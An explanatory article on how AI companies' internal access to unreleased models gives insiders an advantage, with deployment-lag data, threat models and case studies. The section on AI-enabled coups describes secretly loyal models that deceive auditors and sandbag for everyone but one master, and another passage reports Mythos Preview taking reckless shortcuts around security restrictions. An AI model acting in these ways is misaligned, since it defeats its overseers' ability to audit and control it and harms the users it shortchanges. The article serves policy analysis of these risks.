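# Privileged access to unreleased AI models as a source of insider advantage

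## What is privileged access to unreleased AI, and who has it?

Privileged access to unreleased AI is the head start that AI companies get by using their own models before anyone else can. For days, weeks or months, people inside the company can use a model, or at least know what it can do, while customers, rivals, governments and the public have only older or more restricted models. These companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level in existence. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An insider is a leader, employee or contractor of such a company who can use its unreleased models or knows what they can do. Everyone else is an outsider, though some outsiders also get early access.

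The models are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. They write text and computer code, and increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model that can do a programmer's work is worth both selling and using in-house, and companies usually use it in-house first. Researchers, critics and the companies disagree about how much advantage this early access gives insiders, and over whom.

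### From training run to general release

The fullest public record of an AI model's early history is for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a type of technical report that developers publish with a new model.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text (here a mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models). During this stage the company saves copies of the model, called snapshots, which its researchers can test. Mythos Preview showed signs during training that it would be unusually strong, so the people watching the run were presumably the first to know.

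Further training, or post-training, then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as the company wants. At this stage, Anthropic hires crowd workers as contractors through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anyone who rates the answers of a model in training sees a little of it long before release, but has much less access than someone who can give the model work to do. Several versions of the model exist by now, including a helpful-only version with no safeguards.

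For most models, internal testing used to blend into internal use with little formality. Once a snapshot had done well enough on tests during training, Anthropic's staff could start working with it. With Mythos Preview, the company added a 24-hour hold. During the hold, a small testing group had the model while specialists in alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended), interpretability (what goes on inside it) and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. One check replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company. Research leadership reviewed the combined recommendation before lifting the block, and on 24 February 2026 the first early version opened to the wider staff, who used it heavily. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report, lists uses in research and development, model training, security and work on safeguards, both with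 and without frequent human involvement.

OpenAI restricts internal access in a similar way. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had to pass alignment evaluations and then a period of restricted deployment before the company made it more broadly available internally as a coding agent, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). So insiders at both companies got access at different times, and someone senior presumably decided when the rest could have it.

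The first outsiders to use Mythos Preview were pilot users and testers. Anthropic gave the model to several external groups, including government organisations, to examine what it could do in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons. Such testers have access before release to evaluate the model, not to run their own ministry or laboratory on it. Partners, however, can use the model for their own work. From April, organisations that maintain important software infrastructure could use Mythos Preview for their own cybersecurity work through Project Glasswing. Glasswing is a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted organisations a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot have.

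General release is the point at which any paying customer can use a model. Anthropic never gave Mythos Preview a general release, largely because it could find and exploit software flaws that nobody had yet discovered. On 9 June, it instead released a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to customers. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this was the first model of its tier on general sale. The release came fifteen weeks after the first internal use of a Mythos-class model.

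The last stage can also be reversed. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for all users, when the public had had Fable 5 for three days. Access did not return until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

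### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words and adds that a system still in development does not count as deployed until it is functioning and doing tasks of value to the company.

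Under a strict reading of "exclusively" in the earlier definition, Mythos Preview stopped being an internal deployment as soon as the first outside pilot user logged on, even though Anthropic's own staff kept using it for the same things. For this reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, whether or not outsiders can also buy it. The paper defines privileged work as work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure: AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and keeping the core systems running.

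That fixes one hole and, I would add on behalf of nobody in particular,

 opens another. An unreleased model that executives consult only about strategy or lobbying does none of the listed tasks, so it would drop out of the count. For a question about insiders the plainest sense works best: internal deployment is putting a model to work inside the company that built it, whether or not anyone outside can use it.

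The number of people with access varies. Stix and colleagues describe three possibilities: the whole company has the model, perhaps including contractors if their contracts allow it; only selected teams have it; or only a handful of people at the top have it, in the extreme case the chief executive alone. Access to Mythos Preview expanded from a small testing group to wide internal use in about a day. Outsiders mostly cannot tell which arrangement a company has at a given time, and Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use such models, how senior they are, and what tiers of access exist.

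### Five sources of the gap

The model access gap is the difference between what insiders can do with AI and what a given group of outsiders can do with it at the same time. The term comes from *Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026), a forum post arguing that independent safety researchers should have the same models as company employees. Nardo's outsiders are those researchers, auditors, and others trying to make the technology turn out well; the post sets aside the public, trailing AI companies and, for the most part, governments. Here the term covers any outsider, so the group must always be specified. In April 2026, for example, the gap was far smaller for a Glasswing partner doing cybersecurity than for a graduate student.

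Nardo names five things that can produce a gap, in descending order of how severe they seem likely to be.

The first is non-release, where the company never sells the model or gives it only to a few partners. Mythos Preview is the obvious example. Nardo, writing during the export-control suspension, thought it plausible that this would be the last generation the general public could buy, but it wasn't. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in September, with ordinary paying customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

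Deployment lag is the time between a model's first use inside a company and its general release. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. How far a lag puts outsiders behind depends on how fast models are improving. Uplift is how many times more productive people are with a model than without it. Nardo divides the uplift from today's best internal model by the uplift from the best one a fixed time δ earlier, giving the ratio Uplift(T) / Uplift(T − δ). If uplift grows exponentially, this ratio stays constant. If uplift grows faster than that, the ratio rises, and the same three-month lag puts outsiders further behind each time. Any claim that uplift will grow that fast is a forecast.

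Safeguards can make access unequal even when everyone gets the same model on the same day. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. More than 95% of sessions in the company's early data never triggered them, but most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model. Nardo guessed that safeguards would matter little for safety researchers, but several people replying to the post disagreed, reporting blocked requests in security-related research and even in document review.

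Cost and usage limits also restrict access. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word). At launch, Anthropic planned to include the model in subscriptions at no extra charge for two weeks, then require subscribers to buy usage credits until the company had enough computing capacity. A person who asks a few questions a day will hardly notice these limits, but they will constrain a small institute that wants to run hundreds of agents around the clock, possibly so much that its access is of little practical use.

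The fifth source is elicitation, meaning techniques that get more out of a given model, such as fine-tuning it on a particular kind of task or building better software around it. Anthropic reports that, on a test of speeding up computer code, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard software around it and 427-fold with an experimental version. Someone with the same model but without the experimental software would have stayed near the lower figure. Nardo does not expect elicitation to give insiders a large advantage, arguing that a model well tuned for a company's own tasks will also be good at most other people's. That seems reasonable for programming but less so for work unlike anything the company does, a possibility Nardo also raises.

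### Using a model and knowing about it

All five sources concern use of unreleased models. Insiders also know what the next model can do, where it fails, roughly when it will ship and who will get it. Use and knowledge often go together, but a person can have one without the other. A board member who has read the test results may never have used the model, and a contractor who compares pairs of answers has used it but may have little idea what it is.

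Information about a model and access to it reach the public at different times. Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, and ordinary customers waited another nine weeks for a model of that class. During those nine weeks, anyone could read the model's results on a long list of tests, but almost nobody could run it. The published information was also incomplete, because Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its risk report, partly to protect commercial secrets, while leaving them open to its technical employees.

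The public can learn about a released model from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reports. Kwon and Casper point out that information about a model used only by insiders gets out when the company chooses to disclose it. Some of that information emerges only through use. The 24-hour test of Mythos Preview missed the most worrying behaviour that Anthropic saw in the model, such as reckless shortcuts around security restrictions. That behaviour appeared over the following weeks, as employees used early versions for real work.

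## Why might a private capability lead give insiders decisive power?

Most advantages do not let their holder override everyone else. The argument that having a better model than everyone else for a few months might do so has five premises.

1. The most capable models exist first inside a few companies.
2. Few people control the use of those models.
3. The models help with tasks that win power, such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons research.
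4. Outsiders have no equal model with which to defend themselves or compete.
5. The lead lasts long enough for insiders to use it.

The argument requires all of its premises to be true in the same field and against the same outsiders. In April 2026 the public had nothing like Claude Mythos Preview, but that is little evidence of whether Anthropic could have prevailed against Google, let alone the US government.

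The best AI models exist first inside the companies that develop them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal use as normal for a frontier company's most advanced models. Whether few people control these models depends on what control means. Many people at Anthropic could use Mythos Preview, but a much smaller group decides on release, computing power and who else gets access, and some of its members say so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in February that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, as Fortune (2026) reported. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. These remarks are decent evidence about who makes the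 decisions, but weak evidence about what those people could do with a model.

The claim that AI models can do the tasks that win power is still partly a forecast. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws, but nobody has shown that a model can plan better than a government. The claim that outsiders lack equal models is often true of the public but much less true of rival developers, who have unreleased models of their own.

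The lengths of past leads are known, but whether a lead is long enough depends on what insiders want to do with it. The fifteen-week lag for Mythos-class models was plenty of time to search software for flaws but far too little to build a weapons factory. Anyone who expects a lead to give insiders decisive power therefore has to forecast either that leads will get longer or that much more will happen during them.

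### Exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. No such AI existed when they wrote, but they thought it plausible within five or ten years.

Much of the power in this account comes from the number of AI workers a company could run. If, by 2030, an AI system needs no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, an AI company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies. Each would work around the clock, or about five times a person's hours, which gives the equivalent of 5 billion to 50 billion workers. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about the brain, but even an error of a factor of 100 would leave a company with the equivalent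 of at least 50 million workers.

If everyone had such systems, people could use them to keep one another in check. Forethought expects access to concentrate instead, both between AI projects and within them.

Only a few AI projects already compete for the lead. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Rising costs could reduce the number further, since one estimate projected that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A government might merge the remaining projects for security, or one project might automate AI research first and pull ahead of the others. The leader could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. For safety reasons, it would probably never sell its best hacking and weapons-design capabilities,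 and it would sell the rest only after a delay.

In 2025, many employees within a project could use helpful-only models. The report expects companies to tighten that access as models become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand an exemption by arguing that unmonitored access makes them more productive or reduces legal liability. Executives can also direct computing power to their own work. Once AI does the AI research, the company no longer needs human researchers, so it loses its main reason for giving many people access. A handful of executives or officials might then have far stronger AI than anyone outside realised.

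Exclusive access also worsens the report's two other risk factors. Singular loyalty means the AI systems replacing soldiers, officials or staff obey one leader or a small group. Secret loyalty means a system appears to serve its institution while covertly working for someone else. A head of state with a superior AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, and then whether those systems were obedient enough to support a coup. A chief executive could have an AI workforce plant a secret loyalty that auditors, with their weaker tools, would miss. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access. A secretly loyal model could give its master full effort and everyone else slightly worse answers, so only the master would have access to its full capability, even if the model was on general sale.

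In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson was more cautious about exclusive access on its own. He thought it "a lot less clear" that a head of state could stage a coup with nothing else. The obvious use of the advantage would be to get loyal AI into the armed forces. Without that step, a coup would take something like a superintelligent AI designing new weapons and automated factories producing them. An AI company gets exclusive access by default, but it has no public office from which to order an army to obey it, so it must hide any loyalty it builds into a model. Someone might discover that loyalty five years later by running a better test on a stored copy of the model.

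### Power that builds up unseen

Stix and colleagues argue that a company could get that far without outsiders noticing, because they have relied on hardware as a signal. A company that needs far more computing power has to buy chips and build data centres, which people can see. If AI systems improve AI mainly by finding better algorithms, a company can advance a long way on the machines it already has.

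Their illustration shows how much a short lag might then hide. In it, algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and an internal model raises that to nine times. The company now makes a normal year's progress in six months, because the square root of nine is three. A three-month deployment lag would therefore hide what used to be six months of progress. The illustration assumes the speed-up, so it isn't evidence that one will occur.

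In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model, perhaps because the company fears leaks. Without oversight, they begin to use it for their own ends. They may intend this from the start or drift into it from harmless uses. Corporate abuse ordinarily needs subordinates and leaves a paper trail. Here the model does the subordinates' work, writing persuasive material, finding people's psychological weak points and coordinating the scheme. AI systems would not go on strike, as employees might, and regulators would be too slow to respond.

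The scenario depends on the group staying small. While a company still runs on human labour, keeping the group small limits productivity, because a model that only five people may use does little to help everyone else work. Anthropic employees used Mythos Preview widely, so many of them knew what it could do. A company can keep a model secret without losing much productivity only when AI has replaced most of the people who would otherwise need access. The danger that Stix and colleagues describe therefore belongs mainly to a later stage of automation than the one they were writing in.

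### The same lead as a national asset

In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney call the same gap America's greatest technological advantage. The outsiders they consider are foreign adversaries. They argue that a country that steals an internal model reaches the frontier at once, whereas one that steals a released model remains a follower. The Cipher Brief makes a similar case for guarding unreleased models, citing expert estimates that Chinese AI was only seven to ten months behind.

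Acharya and Delaney also see a public use for the delay, which they call an "adaptation buffer". Security firms, for example, could use the newest models to repair software before attackers have anything as good. On this view, a private lead protects outsiders if the company shares the model with the right ones.

In the national framing, a company's lead counts as the country's lead, but this is true only if the government can see and use the company's models. Acharya and Delaney recognise this and want companies to tell the government much more about their internal systems. However, some of the best protections against theft, such as security clearances and strict limits on who may use a model, could also make a coup harder to detect, because fewer employees could notice their leaders misusing the model.

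### How much power follows

"Insiders gain an advantage" can mean at least three things, and they need very different amounts of support.

Ordinary commercial advantage means that the company earns more, or improves its products faster, than it would without early access. This requires little more than mild versions of the five premises. Rivals' tools have to be worse for a few months, and the company has to gain more from using the model privately than it loses by not selling it yet. Stix and colleagues add that models are expensive to train but cheap to run. GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train, by one estimate, and then a few cents per query to run. A company with a slight lead can therefore serve a large part of the market. Its competitors, customers and regulators can still resist it by their usual means.

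Outsized influence means that insiders can sway markets, policy or other people's security far more than a company's leaders normally could, although a determined government could still stop them. To have this influence, insiders need others to depend on the company for something they cannot get elsewhere. The company's lead must also extend beyond programming into fields that matter to those who depend on it, or access must be scarce enough to bargain with. Insiders can gain this influence without plotting to do so. For example, a government might come to rely on one company's AI for critical operations and find that the company's leaders have become its advisers. Such dependence could easily outlast the technical lead that created it, since institutions are slow to replace systems they have built their work around.

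Power that nobody can check needs a good deal more:

- The AI must beat the best human experts in several fields that matter for seizing power.
- The lead must hold against rival developers and governments at the same time.
- Insiders must be able to convert what the model produces into force, money or legal authority.
- Someone with access must want to do it.
- Employees and other institutions must fail to stop them.

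Insiders might be able to seize power while controlling only a small part of a country's military. In the AXRP interview, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a faction succeeds by convincing the rest that it has already won. Davidson infers that if machines largely ran a country's army, a plotter might need secret control of only a tenth of its military AI, provided the other nine-tenths were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

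The five conditions are not independent. AI that rapidly improved itself could become superhuman in several fields at once, leave rivals behind and make most employees unnecessary. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities would therefore understate the chance that all five hold. If each had a 70% chance, for example, the result would be about 17%. Disagreement about decisive power is largely about whether AI will improve itself this quickly, and people who doubt that it will can still accept the claims about commercial advantage. Even if it did, insiders would still have to turn their lead in AI into control over the world outside the computer.

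### How Mythos Preview changed the argument

In April 2025, Forethought predicted that companies would withhold advanced hacking capabilities from the public for safety reasons. A year later, Anthropic did so, and for nine weeks a selected few had a capability lead over everyone else in this one field. Because writers now had a real example of a company deciding who could use a model, they worried less about plots and more about gatekeeping.

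In May 2026, Anton Leicht wrote about middle powers, the many countries without a frontier AI developer of their own. Their governments had planned for a world in which good-enough AI would be available to all and those who used it best would win. Leicht argued that after Mythos Preview, economics and security would limit access to the frontier, so this plan no longer worked. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier.

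The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) gives a small example. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic told users whenever a safeguard passed their request to an older model, unless the system flagged the request as possible distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. In those cases, Anthropic could give customers a weaker product without telling them. Protests from AI researchers led the company to apologise and make the switch visible within two days.

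A stronger check came the following day, when the government imposed export controls after Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls led Anthropic to withdraw both new models, which makes it hard to argue that the company already had power nobody could check. But the Stimson Center's complaint applies to agencies as well as firms, because other countries learned that Washington could cut them off at will, and the officials who make such decisions are also a small group with privileged control.

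In *Our principles*, published less than three weeks after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's chief executive described a choice between power held by a few and power spread widely, and presented his company as favouring the second (Altman, 2026). That principle suits OpenAI's business, which sells access to AI. Yet OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, though it planned only days between that and wider release.

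The Stimson Center argues that limiting access to models concentrates power and also that it cannot work for long, citing an estimate that openly downloadable models trail the frontier by six to nine months. If outsiders catch up that quickly, the power a company gains by withholding any one model is also short-lived. The two claims are consistent only if companies keep producing new models and withholding them, so that outsiders are always catching up with the previous one.

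## How large have the gaps been, and how long have they lasted?

Insiders have had access to new models from a few weeks to about ten months before customers. The longest known lags were for OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1, between 2022 and 2024. Lags probably shortened in 2025, as competition pushed companies to release quickly, then lengthened again in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. These estimates are rough because companies rarely publish when their staff began using a model.

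### The known dates

Where a company has not given that date, the next best evidence is the day outside testers got the model, since staff must have had it by then. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these dates from published reports, using Claude for the research and spot-checking the results. For the two oldest cases, *How useful is the information you get* also gives estimates by Buck, a safety researcher who works outside the companies but often talks to their staff.

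| Model | First known internal use | Announcement | Tester or partner access | General release | Lag in days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | By August 2022 | March 2023 | From about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 210 | Buck; miclchen |
| o1 | By November 2023, as "Q*" | 12 September 2024 | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | About 300 | Buck; miclchen |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Unknown | 19 July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's public statements |
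| GPT-5 | By 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Never | 42 to partners | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Unknown; 105 from first use of Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
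| Claude Fable 5.1 | Unknown | 1 September 2026 | August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | At least 14, probably at most 92 | Anthropic |

The gap for GPT-6 Astra is less certain because the date of its first internal use is unknown. OpenAI released the model to its first customers on 3 September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The model existed by mid-August, when Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing its release because the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. The gap was therefore at least about 20 days, and could have been several times that.

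The table has the least information about the olympiad model. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and its chief executive said the company would not release a model with that level of ability for many months. GPT-5, a different model, went on sale 19 days later, which shows that a general release doesn't necessarily close a known gap.

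Most of the figures marked "at least" are probably too low, perhaps by a lot. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before its launch. Measured from tester access alone, the gap would be only those nine days. Buck instead counts ten months of secrecy, starting from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*. That count is probably too long, because what existed in November 2023 was presumably an early form of the method and not the model that customers eventually got.

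Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff also puts a rough upper limit on the gap. Anthropic says the model's training data run up to June 2026. A finished version is very unlikely to have existed before then, so staff had it for at most three months before customers did, although they may have used less complete versions earlier.

### When the lags shrank and grew

In 2024, gaps of months were still normal at OpenAI. Outside testers had versions of GPT-4o from early March, about ten weeks before its launch on 13 May. The known minimum gaps for later models are shorter, at 28 days for GPT-5, seven for Claude Sonnet 4.5, eleven for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Claude Opus 4.6.

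These figures are minimums, so they can't establish the steep decline they appear to show. A company that gives testers a model one week before launch may have used it for two weeks or for six months. The drop could mean that companies released faster, or only that they gave testers less time. Buck provides better evidence, writing that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after they finish training and evaluating them. The reason given is plausible. After ChatGPT, OpenAI was far enough ahead to hold back GPT-4 for seven months, but it has since lost most of that lead. If a company waited that long today, a competitor would probably be selling something better by then. This is one person's judgement, though Buck is well connected.

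Mythos Preview was an exception in 2026, because Anthropic held it back over its hacking ability and not for lack of competition. On 28 May the company said it had made "swift progress" on stronger safeguards and would offer models of that level to all customers within weeks (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). Fable 5 followed twelve days later. The lag therefore depended largely on how long the safeguards took to build. If companies now time releases this way, competition will do less to shorten lags for the most dangerous models, which matter most here and need the most safeguard work.

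### Why the number of days misleads

The length of a gap depends on when the count starts. For GPT-4, the gap is about seven months counted from the end of pretraining, but OpenAI is usually said to have had the model in-house for six. For Mythos Preview, the count can start on 24 February, when staff got access to an early version, or on the later, unpublished date when the final version was ready. First internal use is the better starting point for working out what insiders could do, because a working early version already gives them an advantage, while the final version's completion date is more useful for judging whether a company withheld a finished product.

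The end of a gap is just as hard to date, because customers get different abilities at different times. The 105 days between the first use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 is a fair figure for most office work and programming, but not for cybersecurity. Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and so, by Anthropic's account, did about as well on them as that older model. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was apparently the first Fable model that everyone could use to search source code for flaws. Anthropic let customers use Claude Opus 5 for this from July, but that model is weaker on almost all of the company's hacking tests. The wait for a Mythos-class model was therefore about 189 days for this task. For people building a rival frontier model, the wait continued after Fable 5's release, because another of its safeguards sends requests about that kind of work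 to an Opus model.

Since progress also varies in speed, it helps to convert the lag into points on a scale of general capability. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on a large number of tests into one score. The company fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points. In its September account Anthropic puts Mythos 5, from June 2026, at 159.46. The conversion then goes as follows:

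- Rate of progress: (159.46 − 130) ÷ 24 months ≈ 1.23 points a month
- Length of the lag: 105 days ÷ 30.4 ≈ 3.45 months
- Value of the lag: 3.45 × 1.23 ≈ 4.2 points

The lag's value in points depends on the period used to calculate the rate of progress. The company's best released score rose by 2.52 points in the 84 days between 9 June and 1 September 2026, and at that pace the 105-day lag is worth about 3.2 points. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's long commentary on the company's August report, treats 1.5 points as roughly a month of progress, which would make the lag worth about 5.2 points. Three to five points is more than the step from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, but well within the width of the 95% interval for Mythos 5's score, which runs from 156.30 to 165.46. The index is precise enough to show how fast models improve over a year or two, but not to rank two neighbouring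 models with much confidence.

An average rate also understates sudden jumps like Mythos Preview. At that rate, the 42 days between the model's first internal use and its announcement were worth only 1.7 points, but by thezvi's reading of the index, the model was several months ahead of the earlier trend. During those six weeks, insiders were comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6, the best Claude model on sale. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Outside testers also gave both models an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution rests on five main insights. Mythos Preview found four of them and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated, from a simplified version of the problem, that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find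 the four.

So a short lag can still mean a large gap if a jump occurs during it. It is less clear whether jumps are becoming more common. Anthropic calculated in April that its index had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the run-up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the comparison starts. By September, Anthropic had results from later models and concluded that the jump was a one-off, after which the index went back to rising at about its old rate.

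### Model 2

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had a more capable model than Mythos 5, the strongest it had offered outside the company at that time. Its August *Risk Report* calls the new model only Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026), staff use it heavily to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work. The *Risk Report* covers events up to 15 July, so Model 2 was presumably in use inside the company by then, at least a month before the public learned that it existed.

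How much better the model is depends on the test. On the general index, it scores only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, a gap equal to the month of progress already mentioned. Anthropic describes a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

The difference is much larger on CoBench, which Anthropic built to measure how well models help with its own research and engineering. Each test gives the model a problem that Anthropic's engineers once solved, along with the code, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood at the time. The model looks for the root cause, and another model grades the answer against the actual cause. Thezvi reports that Model 2 found 62.8% of the causes, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Model 2's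 lead over Mythos 5 is 12.5 points, a little over a third of the 34.7 points between Mythos 5 and 85%.

CoBench probably overstates the gap between the models somewhat, because Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably. Model 2 would presumably solve most of those too, so the gap across everything the engineers do would be smaller. The general index may instead understate what Model 2 can do in its own job, if Anthropic never gave it the broad range of skills that a product needs, as thezvi suspects. The two figures are reasonably consistent if Model 2 is mainly a specialist in Anthropic's work.

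The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of these. The *Risk Report* adds that there are no current plans to release the model externally. Staff use Model 2 heavily, but it could still be exploratory, since a company might keep using an experiment that proved useful internally. thezvi lists less innocent-sounding possibilities, such as that the model is too dangerous to sell or that selling it would speed up competitors. The published evidence is not enough to choose between these explanations, and more than one could be true.

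Anthropic is the best source on Model 2, but it has something to gain from appearing to be ahead. Still, the disclosure invited criticism that the company was keeping its best work to itself. The modest size of the claim also makes it easier to believe, since a company that only wanted to boast would probably have claimed more than a month's progress.

Anthropic's next release suggests that the general part of the gap was short-lived. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1. The company says this is neither Model 2 nor Model 1, another internal model about as capable as Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 scores 2.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index, while Model 2 scores 1.5 points above it. Anthropic recalculates the index each time and the margins of error are wide, so this does not prove that customers had a better model than Model 2. But within about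 seven weeks of mid-July, they probably had one that was as good at most things. On CoBench, Mythos 5.1 did only somewhat better than Mythos 5, so Model 2 may well have kept its lead in Anthropic's own kind of work.

### An outside measurement

Almost all of these comparisons come from the developer. METR provided a partial exception in August, when it compared Mythos 5.1, before its release, with publicly available models and concluded that it was likely more capable. Mythos 5.1 most clearly outperformed Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, where it did markedly better. METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for such tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on two tests that need more judgement, one of open-ended research and one of conceptual argument.

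METR had ten working days with the model and ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, so it was checking the company's account more than making its own measurements. Still, METR had no product to sell, and it found a moderate, uneven gap a few weeks before release.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

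Mathematics gives outsiders a rare chance to see what an unreleased model can do. A computer can check each step of a proof written in the language Lean, so outsiders can verify the proof without trusting the people who produced it, who may have something to gain.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, describes the first of the results. A member of staff told an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The model failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts. The best earlier bound was 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

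OpenAI's result followed on 5 September. Its researchers had heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. They had an internal model that they described as a "step change" in performance, and they set it to work on all the problems still open. After about 88 hours, it had shown that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled the Navier–Stokes problem after some 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof along with a version in Lean. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that the model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

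OpenAI heard the rumours on Tuesday 1 September and released Astra on Thursday 3 September. While the first customers were trying Astra, which OpenAI presented as its new flagship, the company was already running a stronger model. Anyone who measured the gap from Astra's release date would have wrongly concluded that it had just closed.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, again using an unreleased research version. He published millions of lines of Lean to support a proof of more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The report of his proof on 20 November came 102 days after Anthropic's August post, almost exactly the lag for Mythos-class models. In that time unreleased Claude models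 went from failing at the most famous problem in mathematics to producing a computer-checked proof. An average rate of progress would not have suggested such a jump.

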